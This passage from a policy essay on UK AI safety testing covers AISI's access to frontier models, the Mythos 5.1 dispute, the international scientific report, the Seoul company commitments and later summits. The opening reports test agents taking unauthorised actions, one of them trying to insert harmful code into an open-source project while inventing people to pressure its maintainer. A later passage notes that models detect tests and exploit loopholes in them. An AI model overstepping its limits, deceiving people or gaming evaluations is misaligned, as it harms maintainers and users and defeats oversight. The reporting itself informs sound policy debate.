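AISI had more trouble testing a later version, Mythos 5. Ticong writes that its researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents that summer, across 10 of 122 test runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to urge the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainers did not accept the code, and investigators found no harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' cyber safeguards, so the test did not reflect normal use. Anthropic accepted that its model's behaviour had contributed, along with failures in security controls, and paused some external cyber evaluations. The episode showed why outside testing is useful, but also that it carries its own risks.

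Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, the Financial Times reported. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI had tested Mythos 5, which was also limited to American organisations, so that restriction does not explain the omission. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that week.

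The 2024 reports on Claude 3 contradict the claim that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic released without involving AISI beforehand. That claim appears in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and in Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* attributes a broader claim to the Financial Times, that no company had ever withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample. Mythos 5.1 may have been Anthropic's first omission since it began sharing models in 2024, but the government's secrecy makes this impossible to check.

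A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure first, because "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

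Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, so the decision on Mythos 5.1 may have been largely Washington's. But such a standing policy would be hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

The request was consistent with the wording agreed at Bletchley, which gave each government a role in testing the models developed in its own country, but much less consistent with the promise to collaborate. Britain could in principle still have tested each model after the Americans, but companies often have little time between finishing a model and releasing it, and a long American review could have taken up all of that time. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that British observers feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

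By 11 October, the White House had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again give Britain early access to their models without displeasing the administration. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's next model in the series, before its release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, AISI drew on pre-deployment tests to warn that the actions of AI agents were becoming harder to oversee.

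The Next Web had suggested that Anthropic's next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception or the start of a policy. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 was an exception. But British access is still not secure, because a request from a White House office seems to have been enough to interrupt it, and the office could ask again. The companies had been willing to accept some delay and risk to work with AISI, but at least one apparently gave way when its own government objected.

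### Should testing be a legal duty?

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 revived calls for compulsory testing. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety tests mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent". He added that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, so leaving the testing to the US could make it worse and less international.

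Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, drew a different lesson. He thought that the US government increasingly saw its country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that an AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". If he is right, a British law might make matters worse, because American officials could see it as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Companies also object on practical grounds. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction.

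The case for a law is strongest where voluntary testing has failed. It would apply equally to companies that don't cooperate, and it could require AISI to publish which models it had tested and set out in advance what happens when a model fails. But AISI's most useful work has involved early versions of models and confidential details of their safeguards. A company that shares these willingly might hand over only the legal minimum if testing became compulsory.

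Jurisdiction is a harder problem. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, much as the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the European market. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so such a rule would not have applied to it. The rule might have covered Claude Fable 5.1, the publicly available version, which is built on the same underlying model but blocks some of the most sensitive work. Testers would then have needed a right to examine the model with those blocks removed.

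Successive British governments have promised AI legislation but not delivered it. Sunak's government eventually said it would develop "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a private member's bill that would make it illegal to build superintelligent AI in Britain, as Jones reported. Ministers would also have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it, and limit them. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

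Ministers have preferred to pursue AI regulation internationally. In October, the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation, according to Butcher's "UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban" (2026). In December, Business Quarter reported in "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

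The American government has far more power over most of the companies concerned. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, but on 9 October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Even if Washington made testing compulsory, Britain would still need its permission, or at least its tolerance, to see American models before release.

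## The scientific report and the summits that followed

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley was a review of existing research, so it required no early access to anyone's models. The countries at the summit agreed to support Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, in leading it. According to the UK government, the report was to assess what researchers knew about the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, set priorities for further work and inform later summits. This was a modest task compared with testing models, but it had a named leader, and anyone could check whether the report was published.

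Bengio's team published an interim version of the report in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The team also issued two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025 because it decided the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, according to a press release from the International AI Safety Report (2025).

### Who writes the report, and who reads it

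More than 30 people wrote the latest edition, and AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran its secretariat. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers have full discretion over the content. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and makes it harder for governments to weaken the findings, but it also leaves them free to ignore findings they never agreed to.

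The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated aim is to bring the evidence together so that policymakers can decide for themselves. The omission probably has a diplomatic reason too, since China, India and the EU could hardly all endorse the same advice on regulation.

The contributors are a broader group than critics of Bletchley might have expected. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the summit's roundtable on harm to society, is a senior adviser. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation reviewed the text, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers known for their scepticism about AI hype, also contributed.

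The interim version recorded much disagreement, including over how likely humans are to lose control of AI. The first full edition covered a wide range of harms, among them bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second dropped these to focus on "emerging risks" at the frontier, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though it kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy.

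Some of its findings bear directly on what governments had planned at Bletchley. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave the public exposed. Other findings were soon out of date. In February 2026, the report said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but newer models could do much longer tasks within the year.

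There is much less evidence that governments have used the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page republishes it and names the Australian on the panel, which shows that officials are circulating the report but not that it changed a decision. British and Indian ministers wrote warm forewords to the 2026 edition, but neither foreword names a policy that came out of the first edition.

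Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. It is not among the countries that nominated panel members, although China is. American companies and academics still took part, so the science probably suffered little. But the government with the most power over frontier developers no longer endorses the shared account of the risks, and a shared understanding was the first achievement Sunak claimed for Bletchley.

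The report now has a newer and larger UN counterpart, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026. The panel draws its members from all five UN regions, and this first report covers seven areas, including human rights, culture and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and it describes much the same dilemma about evidence as Bengio's team. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa signed the message that accompanied its release.

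The UN panel has a more secure place in international politics because its yearly reports feed into a UN meeting on AI governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026 and due in New York in May 2027, whereas Bengio's report depends on governments continuing to volunteer their support. His team narrowed the 2026 edition partly to avoid duplicating the UN's work. Bengio's report is still more useful to governments that want detail on frontier risks, and it began more than two years earlier.

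### What 16 companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. But the summit produced the most specific text of the series, and the promises in it came from companies.

Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to do the following:

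- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them;
- explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model crosses one;
- publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The companies promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This commitment goes far beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration because it names the companies, sets a deadline and describes a situation in which keeping the promise would cost a lot of money. Its weakness is that each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Computer Weekly that they would need regulation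 behind them.

Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have fixed the main flaw in the company commitments, but governments had not agreed on any by the end of the Paris summit.

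The companies did better. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had such frameworks before Seoul. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others published theirs in the final days before the Paris summit, and the timing is good evidence that they did so because of their promise. Even so, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16 companies had not kept their promises in full.

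Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, including ten of the original 16, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Of the other six original signatories, IBM and Samsung had published documents that did not cover severe risks from frontier models, while Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had a framework.

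A company can publish a framework that does little to restrain it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which was central to the Seoul promise. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development.

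Stelling and colleagues accept that this is a severe standard for a young industry, and they scored what the companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. But they found that a company could have scored 54% by copying its rivals' best practice on every point. They also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although the Seoul text required them to give reasons for changes.

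Anthropic did give reasons for the most important change of this kind. Its earlier policy had implied that it would pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this position in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards no company could put in place alone. It also argued that pausing while less careful rivals carried on could leave the world less safe.

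Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They also point out that the old policy already had an escape clause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Two months later, it held Mythos back from the public, so it could still show restraint without the pledge. But the Seoul commitment was valuable because it was supposed to hold regardless of what competitors did, and the company that pioneered such policies had now said publicly that it could not make that promise alone.

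### From company policies to state law

The idea behind the Seoul commitments predates Bletchley. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Ahead of the summit, the British government asked leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", a name very close to that of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published their policies before the summit opened.

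The government also listed 42 good practices, and researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and elsewhere used them to score each company. Bletchley therefore led six large companies to put their policies in writing at the same time, in a form outsiders could compare. This was one of the summit's more useful results, although it is not in the Declaration. The Seoul summit then turned the request into a promise with a deadline and extended it to companies that Britain had not asked in 2023.

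Some governments have since made such frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in "New York RAISE Act" (2026). Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (2026). In the EU, companies can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to give regulators a framework.

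Two accounts of the origins of the laws in California, New York and the EU give the summits no role. Anthropic says its own policy and those that followed it informed the laws, and Williams and Freund also trace them to company frameworks. California's legislators were considering compulsory safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, in a bill that the governor later vetoed. The state would very likely have returned to the subject without the summits.

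The summits mattered more in spreading the practice. By the time SB 53 passed in September 2025, most of the large American developers had already published a framework because of Seoul, and a company can't easily call a law unworkable when it has already done what the law requires. So the summits probably made these laws easier to pass, though nobody has shown that they caused them. The laws now seem to be doing more than the promises did. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but describes the frameworks as still having "weak teeth".

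Britain, which had asked for the policies in the first place, still has no such law.

### Paris widens the agenda

France called the third meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust theme. The closing statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, covered access to the technology, jobs and energy use as well as security.

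News reports put the number of signatories at 58, 60 or 61. The counts probably differ because some signatories were added late and because not all reporters counted the EU and the African Union Commission, which signed alongside individual countries. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain refused.

Washington's reasons have to be inferred mostly from J.D. Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said he had not come to talk about safety, warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and criticised European rules for burdening American companies. Britain said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Its spokesman denied that Britain was following the American lead. The complaint about national security was reasonable, but the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written,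 had been no clearer about governance.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the risks of advanced AI. Many safety researchers agreed with him. The organisers argued that AI already affects workers, public services and poorer countries, and that a summit about the technology should include them. Unions and campaigners had demanded much of this in their open letter before Bletchley. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for the next summit, made a similar argument in a foreword to the 2026 scientific report. He wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he called for fair access to computing power and data.

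The organisers were right that the agenda needed widening, but in practice this meant less work on safety, which it did not have to. Paris was the deadline for the company frameworks and the natural occasion for governments to present their shared thresholds. Organisers who took the Seoul promises seriously would have asked Mistral, a French company, why it had no framework. Instead, outsiders like The Midas Project checked who had complied. France could let the matter drop because nothing agreed at Bletchley or Seoul required the next host to follow up.

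### New Delhi

India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was much larger than Bletchley, and close to 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The declaration is voluntary and focuses on the benefits of AI and who shares in them, which probably made it easy for the Trump administration to accept. The United States and China had now both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which required them to do anything, but they had not backed the same text at Seoul or Paris.

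Safety remained on the agenda in New Delhi as one of seven themes. Bengio's team published the report's second edition two weeks earlier so that delegates could use it, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister, wrote that the summit would showcase it. But the United States declined to back the report and still endorsed the summit's declaration, and a government that wanted to talk only about growth could easily do so.

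Velasco, Schuler and colleagues reviewed the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published by the Oxford Martin School in July 2026. They welcomed the growing participation and the line-up of hosts until 2028. But they argued that informal structures, agendas chosen by each host and an improvised secretariat were limiting what the summits could achieve. They proposed a permanent secretariat, agendas coordinated between hosts, technical meetings between summits, and two participation tracks so that a bigger public event would not crowd out the work on frontier AI.

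The co-authors include Bengio and Robert Trager, who had been hopeful about China's presence at Bletchley. Both have an interest in the series continuing, but the record supports their diagnosis. In 2023, Britain secured two further summits and counted them as an achievement, but it secured no agreement on their purpose.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's next attempt goes through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction, and that nations should agree that humans must always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an agreement that he calls the Manchester Compact:

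- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would go further than the Bletchley Declaration, which only encouraged companies to be transparent, but so far they have no details. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. A firmer sign of intent than the guardrails is the extra £500 million his government has put into a package that covers frontier AI testing, as well as cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils.

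The G20 has advantages over the summit series because it meets every year regardless of events and includes both the United States and China. But TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that in September 2026 all G20 members backed American principles that favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. Those principles would give lower priority to risks such as AI escaping human control by improving itself, so Burnham has to persuade the same governments to change their emphasis within about a year. Since he has made a British AI bill wait for an international agreement, a failure at the G20 could also delay legislation at home. Even if he succeeds, another country will take over the presidency at the end of 2027 and choose its own priorities, as France did after Seoul.
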